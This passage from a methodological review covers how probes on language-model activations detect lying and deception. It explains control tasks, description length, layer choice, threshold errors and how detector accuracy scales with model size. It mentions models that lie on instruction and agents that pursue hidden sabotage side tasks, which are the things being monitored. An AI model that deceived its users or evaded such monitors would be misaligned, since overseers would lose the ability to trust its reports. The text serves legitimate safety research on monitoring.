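Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method with probes for parts of speech. They used activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The real task was to give each word in a corpus of parsed sentences one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The control task works as follows:

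1. For each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

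To solve the control task, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and map it to its arbitrary tag. It can get the tag of a word that never appeared in training right only by chance, so the highest possible accuracy is the share of test words seen in training plus some chance matches on the rest.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
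| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large multilayer one adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. By memorising words alone, the large probe could have come within 4.5 points of its score on the real tags, while the linear probe would have fallen 26 points short. The linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% is what it can reach by memorising alone, but it may memorise much less when there is an easier rule for predicting the real tags, so selectivity doesn't divide the score into a memorised part and a genuine part.

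Control tasks still help find errors in current work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained multilayer probes to predict an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses. On all six models the probes were correct at least 82% of the time, but probes trained on random labels did about as well or better (88% versus 82% on one Llama model). There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well just by learning which words were colours.

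Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers, and this bears more directly on model size:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Selectivity | Accuracy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 75.7% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 71.2% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 65.2% |

Probe accuracy for parts of speech is slightly higher on the first layer, but selectivity is clearly higher on the second. This is probably because the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe can more easily identify each word there and recall its usual tag. Two models of different sizes can differ in the same way, and then the difference in probe accuracy would partly reflect how easily the probe can recognise repeated items. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their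 skill as well as on the material.

### Why each word keeps its label

A simpler control would give every example its own random label, but it could only measure how well the probe fits its training set. Held-out accuracy would be at chance for any probe, because the training data would contain no information about the labels of new examples. If all occurrences of a word share a label instead, the probe can apply what it memorised to new sentences, as it could on the real task.

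A control task with random labels tests a probe's capacity to memorise only if the same items appear in both training and test data, which is easy to overlook when the items are larger than words. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D and reran its probes with five-fold cross-validation. If each question appears only once, every test question is new, and control accuracy stays near 25% however much the probe can memorise. The selectivity of more than 25 points that the paper reports for its main probes would then show only that they beat chance.

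How well a linear probe can fit random labels on its training set depends on the width of the activations. Thomas Cover worked this out in 1965. Take $p$ points in $n$ dimensions, with no $n$ of them linearly dependent, and label each one by tossing a fair coin. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate. Dividing it by the total, $2^p$, gives the share

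$$F(p,n) = \frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds points one at a time. A separable labelling of the first $p$ points extends to both labels for the next point only if some separating plane passes through that point, and this condition reduces the dimension by one. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that the number of separable labellings therefore satisfies $C(p+1,n) = C(p,n) + C(p,n-1)$. The formula follows from this recurrence.

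The share $F(p,n)$ equals the chance of getting at most $n-1$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 4,000 training examples, the expected number of heads is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 32.

- At a width of 8,192, the number of heads can't exceed $n-1$, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling.
- At a width of 2,000, it can fit exactly half of them.
- At a width of 1,024, a random labelling is separable only if the number of heads falls about 31 standard deviations below the mean, which in practice never happens.

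The share rises abruptly, from below 0.1% at a width of 1,900 to above 99.9% at 2,100. (A probe's bias term counts as one more dimension.) The formula also applies to real activations if they meet the condition about linear dependence. Regularisation makes it hard for a probe to use directions in which the activations barely vary, so the transition may be less sharp in practice.

A linear probe can't fit 4,000 random labels on a model of width 1,024, but it can fit any such set on a model of width 8,192. This extra capacity doesn't by itself raise the held-out score, because a probe that has perfectly fitted random labels still gets half of the new examples wrong. A held-out AUROC of 0.95 therefore can't come from memorising individual examples.

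Extra capacity does affect held-out scores if the training and test sets share items. Suppose a dataset uses 4,000 facts, each under several prompts, and the split puts some responses about each fact in both sets. If the activations for a fact lie close together, they behave roughly like one point. A linear probe on the large model can then learn an arbitrary label for each of the 4,000 facts and apply it to the test set, whereas a probe on the small model can't fit them all. With 128 facts, a probe on either model could memorise the labels.

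### Measuring the effort with description length

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust their probes by hand to make them selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, she can send a short message.

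In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

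where $q_i(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples gives to the correct label of example $j$. A confident and correct prediction costs close to 0 bits, a coin flip costs 1 bit, and a confident mistake costs more.

For example, take 800 labels of "lie" or "honest" and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The costs per label are invented:

| | First 100 | Next 100 | Next 200 | Last 400 | Total |
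|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 410 bits |
| Large model | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 290 bits |

Without compression, the message takes 800 bits. After 400 training examples the two probes perform equally well, so comparing them only at that point would show no difference. The large model has the shorter description length because its probe reached that performance with fewer examples. Wu and Wei's learning curves for factual truth show the same kind of difference between small and large models.

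Labels assigned at random to individual examples have a long code even when the probe can fit them. At width 8,192, the probe would fit each block it had seen but fail to predict the labels in the next, so the code would average at least one bit per label.

On ELMo's part-of-speech task, description length separated real tags from random ones where accuracy did not. At the layer below the two in the table, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, with a training method that removes unneeded units. The probes started with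 two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Those for real tags kept 33 to 75 units per layer, and those for random tags kept 137 to 481.

Description length is a useful addition to the final score on a scaling curve, but model width can affect it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit penalty for complexity. If a weakly regularised probe overfits the early blocks on an 8,192-wide model, the code gets longer even though the label may be just as easy to read. Voita and Titov's ten probe designs were all tested on the same model, so the stability of their results doesn't rule out an effect of width. A short code shows only that the label is easy to learn from the activations. If every lie in a dataset has an apologetic tone, a probe can produce a very short code by detecting tone instead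 of lying.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang assume that the model cannot help a probe predict random labels, so control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The control accuracies would match if the assumption held, but with random weights they fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer one. Accuracy for Li and colleagues' method, which trains a prefix for the prompt instead of a separate classifier, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

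Accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe must identify a word before it can assign the word its label, and some activations make this easier than others. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can decode the property with how easily it can decode the word's identity, and either can change with model size.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give an example of this. They used linear probes to predict the grammatical form of English words, such as plural or past tense, on models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. The control accuracies below are the difference between their accuracy and selectivity figures:

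| Model | Width | Real labels, start | Control, start | Selectivity, start | Selectivity, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

At the start of the network, accuracy on the real labels is nearly the same across models, but selectivity falls almost to zero on the widest model. Activations at this depth still largely reflect the word itself, and a wider vector lets a linear probe assign arbitrary labels to more words, as Cover's result predicts. The drop in selectivity is therefore not evidence that Llama represents grammatical form worse than GPT-2 Small. Halfway through the network, selectivity varies much less between models.

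Selectivity can also be low because the item itself determines the label. Li and Subramani's probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") often exceeded 80% accuracy in early layers with selectivity close to zero. They attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlates, but the base form is nearly a function of the word, so a probe that can identify words will do well on both the real task and the control task even if the model represents base forms too. The same applies to a truth probe tested on statements that recur in its training data, because each statement's truth is fixed.

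Selectivity is negative whenever the random labels are easier to predict than the real ones, which doesn't show that the activations lack the property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 linguistic properties during the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity stayed below zero for two of the properties, the length of a grammatical link and a word's depth in the parse tree.

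Pimentel and colleagues, who favour powerful probes, suggested a control that changes the activations instead of the labels. A function degrades the activations, and the control measures how much information the probe loses as a result. According to Belinkov, later work found this criterion almost equivalent to control tasks, in theory and in experiments.

### Real features that aren't deception

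High selectivity shows that a probe uses some regularity beyond memorised items, but in deception detection that regularity may be a surface correlate. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore too strong for deception. If the lies in a dataset are more apologetic than the honest answers, a probe can learn tone from a few examples and apply it to new ones, because tone is a real feature of the activations. The random labels have no relation to tone, so control accuracy stays low and selectivity is as high as it would be for a probe that detected lying.

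*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which no control with random labels could help. Researchers often train a truth probe only on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the answer that the task prescribes. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer are then the same probe, because they have the same training data and labels. The two labels differ only when the task calls for a false answer. If such a task has two possible answers, every example that is positive for one label is negative for the other, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth has an AUROC of exactly 0.8 for the prescribed answer. The remedy is to use a dataset in which the two labels differ.

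### A control task for deception

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. For a deception probe, the first step is to find out what recurs across the training and test sets and might reveal the label. In prompted data, this is usually the system prompt or scenario template, and sometimes the fact being asked about. If nothing recurs, there's little point in a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits the control task from a study of character counting for a similar reason, arguing that a token's identity alone can't reveal the answer.

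A recent study of written reasoning offers a good model. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict the label. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. They used two controls:

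- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The share of recovering activations at each position stays the same, so a probe can gain only by predicting that share.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for the real labels, 0.62 for the origin control and 0.55 for the within-position control. Position therefore accounts for little of the score. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real AUROC was only 0.52, and selectivity was −0.02 against the origin control and 0.04 against the within-position control.

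For deception, "template" or "fact" would replace "position". With a dataset of 128 system prompts, half of which call for lying, as in Cooney and colleagues' test set, the training and test data would each include some responses to every prompt.

In the fixed-label control, each system prompt gets a random label that applies to all its responses, so about half the lying prompts count as "honest". This measures how well the probe can recognise individual prompts. The 128 prompts are far fewer than the dimensions of any model in these studies, so the probe has enough capacity at every model size, and control accuracy will mostly depend on how clear a trace each prompt leaves in the response tokens. A second version assigns the random labels to facts instead, and because there are thousands of facts, control accuracy also depends on the width of the model.

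In the within-prompt control, the researcher shuffles the real labels among responses to the same prompt. A probe that only detects an instruction to lie will have high selectivity in the fixed-label control, because it uses a feature that all lying prompts share, while the control assigns labels to prompts at random. In the within-prompt control, its selectivity will be zero if every response to a lying prompt counts as a lie, because shuffling then leaves the labels unchanged. This means that the dataset can't distinguish a probe that detects lying in the response from one that detects the instruction.

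The control is useful when the same prompt produces both honest and deceptive responses. In the long-context part of the *Telling FIBS* dataset, half the answers under each kind of instruction are lies. Shuffling labels within each kind of instruction should therefore lower the control score to about 0.5, and a score well above that on the real labels can't come from the instruction alone.

The control probe should use the same layer, regularisation and training data as the real one, with the same share of positive labels. A single random assignment of labels may happen to be easy or hard to learn, so it is better to average over several. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, used ten permutations of the labels across three training runs. Control accuracy depends on the language model, so the procedure has to be repeated for every model on the curve.

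### Reading selectivity against model size

Suppose the real AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and the fixed-label control starts at 0.55. These invented figures give three possible outcomes:

| Selectivity | Control, small model | Control, large model | Selectivity, small model | Selectivity, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Stays flat | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
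| Falls | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

If selectivity rises with model size, better memorization of prompts doesn't explain the rise in detector accuracy. The larger model's activations make some real regularity easier to read, which could be deception, tone, an instruction to lie or cleaner labels. The other controls and baselines are needed to distinguish between these.

If selectivity stays flat as the model grows, recognising individual prompts became easier by as much as the real task did. The simplest explanation is that the probe improved by recognising prompts, but it may have learned a general rule even though it could have memorised them. If the real labels have a much shorter description length than the random labels on the large model, the probe probably found a rule.

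Falling selectivity is the hardest to interpret. The real score can't exceed 1, so once it is close to that limit, any further improvement in the control lowers selectivity, even if the model's representation of deception has also improved. As with Llama in the table of grammatical forms, the fall may reflect width more than the concept. It shows only that the probe could have nearly reached the large model's score by memorising. A researcher can then weaken the probe until the control score drops and check whether the real score stays high. Hewitt and Liang did this by limiting the rank of the weights, but a linear probe for two classes has only one direction, so its rank can't be usefully reduced. The practical options are stronger weight decay or fewer training examples, which also worked in some of their experiments.

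## Measuring models of different sizes on equal terms

Training a probe on fewer examples limits how much it can memorise, but can also hide a real signal. The number of examples is one of several choices a researcher has to make for every model on a scaling curve. Each choice can change the curve's slope, even if all the models represent deception equally well.

### Training data for each model

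Carmichael's probes predict a model's loss on each token beyond what its output confidence explains. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 dimensions, Carmichael trained them on seven amounts of data:

| Training tokens per dimension | 150 to 450 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with the loss | 0.145 to 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.232 | 0.248 |

Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish from noise. A researcher who stopped at 450 tokens per dimension, about 400,000 tokens in total, would have concluded that this model had almost no signal. At 150 tokens per dimension, the scores were far too low but varied by only 0.005 between runs, so retraining the probe from new random starting points wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

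This is enough to create a false trend. At 350 tokens per dimension, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.214 and the 0.5-billion model would score about 0.15, so scores would appear to rise with model size. With 600 tokens per dimension, the 0.5-billion model scores 0.215, and the apparent rise disappears.

It is less clear what "equal" data would mean. The same total gives a wide model fewer examples per dimension, but the same number per dimension gives it a much larger total. For factual truth, larger models need fewer labels despite their longer vectors, and Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen 2.5 shows how this changes the gap in AUROC between two sizes:

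| Training labels | 0.5B model | 72B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The models are the same in every row, but the difference between them more than triples from 100 to 1,000 labels and then halves. A team with a thousand labels would therefore draw a much steeper scaling curve than a team with a million.

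The remedy is to train each model's probe on more data until its score levels off, and to plot that score. This can take a lot of data. In *Telling FIBS*, probes on the three largest agents were still improving at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. If a score hasn't levelled off, the learning curve should be shown next to it.

### Choosing layers

Testing every layer and reporting the best score favours deeper models, because the maximum of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 at every layer and the test set has 200 lies and 200 honest answers. The standard error at each layer is about 0.022. If the errors were independent, the best of 24 layers would score about 0.04 too high on average, and the best of 80 layers about 0.05 too high. The deeper model would therefore gain an unfair advantage of about 0.01, or less in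 practice, because neighbouring layers make similar errors.

*Character Information in Language Models* avoids this by choosing the layer on different data from the data that produce the score:

1. Split the examples into three parts, keeping all examples of the same word together.
2. Set one part aside, and use the other two to pick the best of 12 evenly spaced layers.
3. Score the probe at that layer on the part set aside.
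4. Repeat for the other two parts and average the scores.

For deception, the researcher would keep together all responses to the same fact or system prompt. The inflation in that study was small (at most 0.019) and didn't grow with depth, which fits the arithmetic above.

Noise in the final score can be a bigger problem. Carmichael chose layers on validation text and then scored 12 models on separate test text. Nine scored lower on the test text, and the average absolute gap was 4.3%. The largest drop was on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 0.275 to 0.236. The test scores were averaged over fewer probes than the validation scores, however.

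A probe at a single layer may also miss evidence that other layers hold. Nordby and colleagues report that the directions for deception rotate from layer to layer. If the direction rotates by 60 degrees between two layers, a probe trained at one keeps only half the signal ($\cos 60° = 0.5$) at the other. Training a new probe at each layer solves that problem. But if the direction rotates because later layers add new evidence and cancel some of the old, each layer holds only part of the evidence, and probes at different layers make partly different mistakes.

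Averaging their scores then cancels some of the mistakes. Let $d$ be the distance between the mean scores of lies and honest answers, measured in standard deviations. If $k$ layers each have separation $d$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the averaged score has separation

$$d_{\text{avg}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

With six layers, $d = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the separation rises to 1.31, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.82 if the scores follow normal distributions.

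If larger models spread the signal over more layers, a single-layer probe would understate the signal in them and flatten the scaling curve. A probe that reads every layer has the opposite bias, because it gets more inputs from a deeper model. As a compromise, *Telling FIBS* reads six layers at the same relative depths in every model. Its linear detector averages the per-layer probes whose training loss is below 0.6 (guessing would give 0.69). The number of layers that pass this cutoff can differ between models, so it would be useful to report it.

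The best choice also depends on the amount of data. On Qwen 2.5 32B, Wu and Wei's single-layer probe was more accurate than their all-layer probe with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and less accurate with more. Probing every model at the same relative depth doesn't solve this either, because the best depth can change with model size, as Manek found for evaluation awareness.

### The wording of the question

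*Telling FIBS* tried three follow-up questions on its sabotage benchmark, ranging from whether the agent had acted against the user's intent to whether it had pursued a hidden side task. The choice of question changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by much less on the larger ones. A curve of AUROC against model size that starts at the smallest model could therefore be steep or fairly flat, depending on the question.

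Cooney and colleagues trained their Did-You-Lie probe with three different questions, and the results show how the slope can change within one family:

| Follow-up question asks whether the model | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| was being honest | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| gave a truthful answer | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The three questions ask for nearly the same information, but balanced accuracy rises more than five times as much for the first as for the third. The team reports only the "lie" version in its main results because it had the highest median across models (0.82, against 0.79 for each of the others). Picking the highest median is a reasonable way to choose a detector, but it isn't a good basis for a claim about how fast detection improves with size.

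Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to wording in this study. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the more capable models, had the widest spread of scores, from 0.73 to 0.87. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probe for each question, while *Telling FIBS* trained one probe on many questions and varied only the test question. Training on varied questions may have made the probes robust on models that could understand all the wordings, but neither study tests this.

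A fair comparison would fix several questions in advance, ask every model all of them, and plot each model's average and range. Picking the best question separately for each model creates the same problem as picking the best layer for each one.

### Setting the threshold

Small decisions about the threshold can change a paper's main result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses detected on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

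The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all ordinary responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher, which means the original allowed more than 1% false alarms.

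For example, suppose 97 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and score close to 0, while three have 10 tokens each and score 0.9. The high-scoring tokens are only 30 out of 19,430, or 0.15%, so the pooled threshold stays close to 0. But three of the 100 responses score above it, so the false-alarm rate is 3%.

Such an error may differ between models on a scaling curve, because it depends on how response length relates to the score, and models differ in how much they write. Detection could appear to improve with size because the larger models' thresholds are too lenient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that thresholds were unstable and that changing the layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

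*Telling FIBS* sets each detector's threshold on the test data so that exactly 1% of innocent steps exceed it. This makes the comparison between models fair, but nobody could set a threshold this way in deployment, where the innocent steps aren't labelled. It would help to also report results with thresholds set on separate data, along with each model's actual false-alarm rate.

### Smooth gains that look like jumps

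Even with correct thresholds, the metric affects the shape of the curve. Suppose that the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that each step up in model size adds exactly 1 to the separation $d$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{share of lies caught at 1\% false alarms} = \Phi(d - 2.33).$$

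| Separation $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Lies caught | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% | 95% |

AUROC improves mostly in the first two steps and then seems to saturate. The share of lies caught barely changes in the first step, then jumps from 9% to 75% over the next two. The separation grew by the same amount at each step, but someone looking at the second row might conclude that the concept emerged in the middle of the range.

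In *Telling FIBS*, the share of side-task steps that the covariance probe caught jumped from 14% to 75% over the three smallest Qwen models and then levelled off. If the scores are roughly normal, applying the same conversion in reverse gives separations of about 1.2, 2.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9 for the five models. The early jump becomes two fairly even steps, but the plateau from 27 billion parameters remains, so it can't be due to the metric.

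Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains in ability come from the metric and not from sudden changes in the model. For example, suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the test counts only answers whose 10 tokens are all correct. If errors are independent, the score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.35 to 0.90.

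Some jumps may still be real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. A jump in probe scores is more convincing if it also appears in the separation $d$ or a similar measure without a ceiling. Wu and Wei avoid the ceiling by plotting the error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$, on a logarithmic scale. On their Qwen 2.5 data, the apparent saturation in AUROC becomes a nearly straight line.

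### What counts as a larger model

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Parameter counts are objective, but they leave out training. Wu and Wei found that probe error keeps falling as pretraining continues at a fixed size, and that it was lower for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models than for the base models at every size. A curve that compares small base models with large chat models would therefore mix the effects of training and size. A capability index also mixes them, as Cooney and colleagues' scores showed.

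Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have both an active and a total parameter count. In Wu and Wei's tests, they behaved like ordinary models of a size between the two counts, closer to the total. But Nemotron 3 Nano's low score in *Telling FIBS* fitted its active count better. Until someone settles this, it makes sense to plot the results against both counts.

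Model family matters at least as much. An earlier probing study of grammar, *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested 59 models on 208 datasets and found that results depended on architecture and instruction tuning as well as size. In Wu and Wei's experiments, doubling a model's size multiplied the truth probe's error by 0.76 in the Qwen 3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral 3. At these rates, halving the error would require a model about 6 times as large in Qwen 3.5 and about 750 times as large in Ministral 3.

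Most model families also come in only a few sizes. If size had no effect, accuracy would still rise with every step up in size one time in six for three models, and one time in 24 for four. Sparse data can also hide a trend. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed probe accuracy over the training of OLMo 2 models. Accuracy rose clearly over 14 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model (a rank correlation of 0.85 with training time) but not over six checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model (0.03). The paper attributes the second result to too few checkpoints. From the correlations alone, a reader might conclude that the larger model had failed to learn.

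### Pythia, where shape mattered more than size

The Pythia models are a good test of size because their developers trained all of them on the same data, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same recipe. Carmichael measured how well a linear probe predicts each model's loss once confidence is held fixed:

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
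| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.21 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.24 |

The signal nearly vanishes in the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads. A third model of that shape, trained on a version of the data without duplicates, scored 0.10. Using nonlinear probes or probing other layers did not recover the signal.

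A team that tested only the models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters would find 0.11, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.24, which looks like a concept emerging somewhere between 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Adding the two smallest models would contradict that interpretation, because they have the strongest signal of all.

Carmichael also followed two models through training. Early on, the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models had similar signals of 0.32 and 0.30. Both signals fell to about 0.13 by step 16,000. The smaller model's signal then recovered to 0.25 by the end of training, while the larger model's ended at 0.11, even though the larger model became better at predicting text. So a model can lose a readable signal while its capabilities improve.

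Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives training. The evidence from the Pythia models is suggestive, but "determines" seems too strong. Depth and number of heads never vary separately between the affected models and the others, so either could be responsible, or something correlated with both. The signal also fluctuates a lot during training. At step 64,000, the signal in the 1.4-billion-parameter model was back at 0.21, level with the final value for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, before it fell again. The permutation test gives a probability of 1 in 28, the lowest possible for two models out of eight, but this is only meaningful if the grouping was fixed before anyone saw the scores.

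The target here is prediction error, and the results may differ for lies. Even within Pythia, the ranking of models depends on the target. The 160-million-parameter model is the best of the eight on Carmichael's measure, but it was close to chance on the in-context association in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

### A regression with family effects

Once the measurements are comparable, the remaining task is to estimate the trend without letting differences between families pass for an effect of size. Carmichael uses a mixed-effects regression, which in full is

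$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} N_i + \gamma_{f(i)} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$y_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on run $j$ (runs may differ in random seed, for example), and $N_i$ is the model's number of parameters. $\gamma_{f(i)}$ gives each family its own starting level, so the slope $\beta$ is estimated only from comparisons within families. $u_i$ is a random offset for each model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation between runs on the same model.

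The offset matters because seven probes trained on one model don't provide seven independent measurements of the effect of size. When Carmichael left it out and treated every run as independent, each model was counted several times and the effect of size appeared highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. With the offset, the same data gave a p-value of 0.285.

For AUROC, the separation $d$ or a similar unbounded measure is a better choice for $y$, because models near the ceiling would otherwise flatten the line. If a study reports one score per model with a standard error $s_i$, the regression can give noisy scores less weight by assigning each score a variance of $\tau^2 + s_i^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread of the model offsets.

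Cooney and colleagues' published scores allow a simplified version, with the capability index in place of $\log_{10} N$ and one level for each developer. The figures below are the change in balanced accuracy for every 10 points on the index, plus or minus one standard error:

| Models | Facts probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 31, ignoring developers | 0.028 ± 0.008 | 0.027 ± 0.009 |
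| All 31, with developer effects | 0.041 ± 0.010 | 0.030 ± 0.009 |
| 11 Qwen models | 0.039 ± 0.017 | 0.052 ± 0.010 |
| 6 Gemma models | 0.062 ± 0.009 | −0.017 ± 0.018 |

Differences between developers don't explain the rise in this study, because controlling for them makes the facts probe's slope steeper. But each developer's models span several generations, so the slope reflects better training as well as larger size.

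A single slope also hides the disagreement between the two probes on Gemma models. It would be better to fit a separate slope for each family, $\beta_{f(i)}$, though six models are too few to estimate these slopes well. A better estimate would require more models. More test questions wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. With about 5,000 examples, sampling error in each model's balanced accuracy is around 0.005, whereas the facts probe's scores scatter around the fitted line by about 0.056.

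Related models are also not independent samples, as *Character Information in Language Models* notes of the 16 models it studies. It therefore computes its interval by resampling whole families instead of single models, and checks whether the slope within families is the same size as the overall slope.

Predicting a larger model's error is a harder test of a scaling law than statistical significance. Wu and Wei fitted their law to the smaller models in each family and predicted the error of the next size up before measuring it. Their prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. On Qwen 2.5, the law's predictions were within 0.02 in 7 of 12 cases when they fitted it to three sizes, and in 10 of 12 when they fitted it to six.

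## Testing the probe on new kinds of data

Measuring two models the same way makes their scores comparable, but both probes may still rely on a cue that the training and test sets share. To expose the cue, a researcher needs data in which the cue appears without a lie, or a lie appears without the cue.

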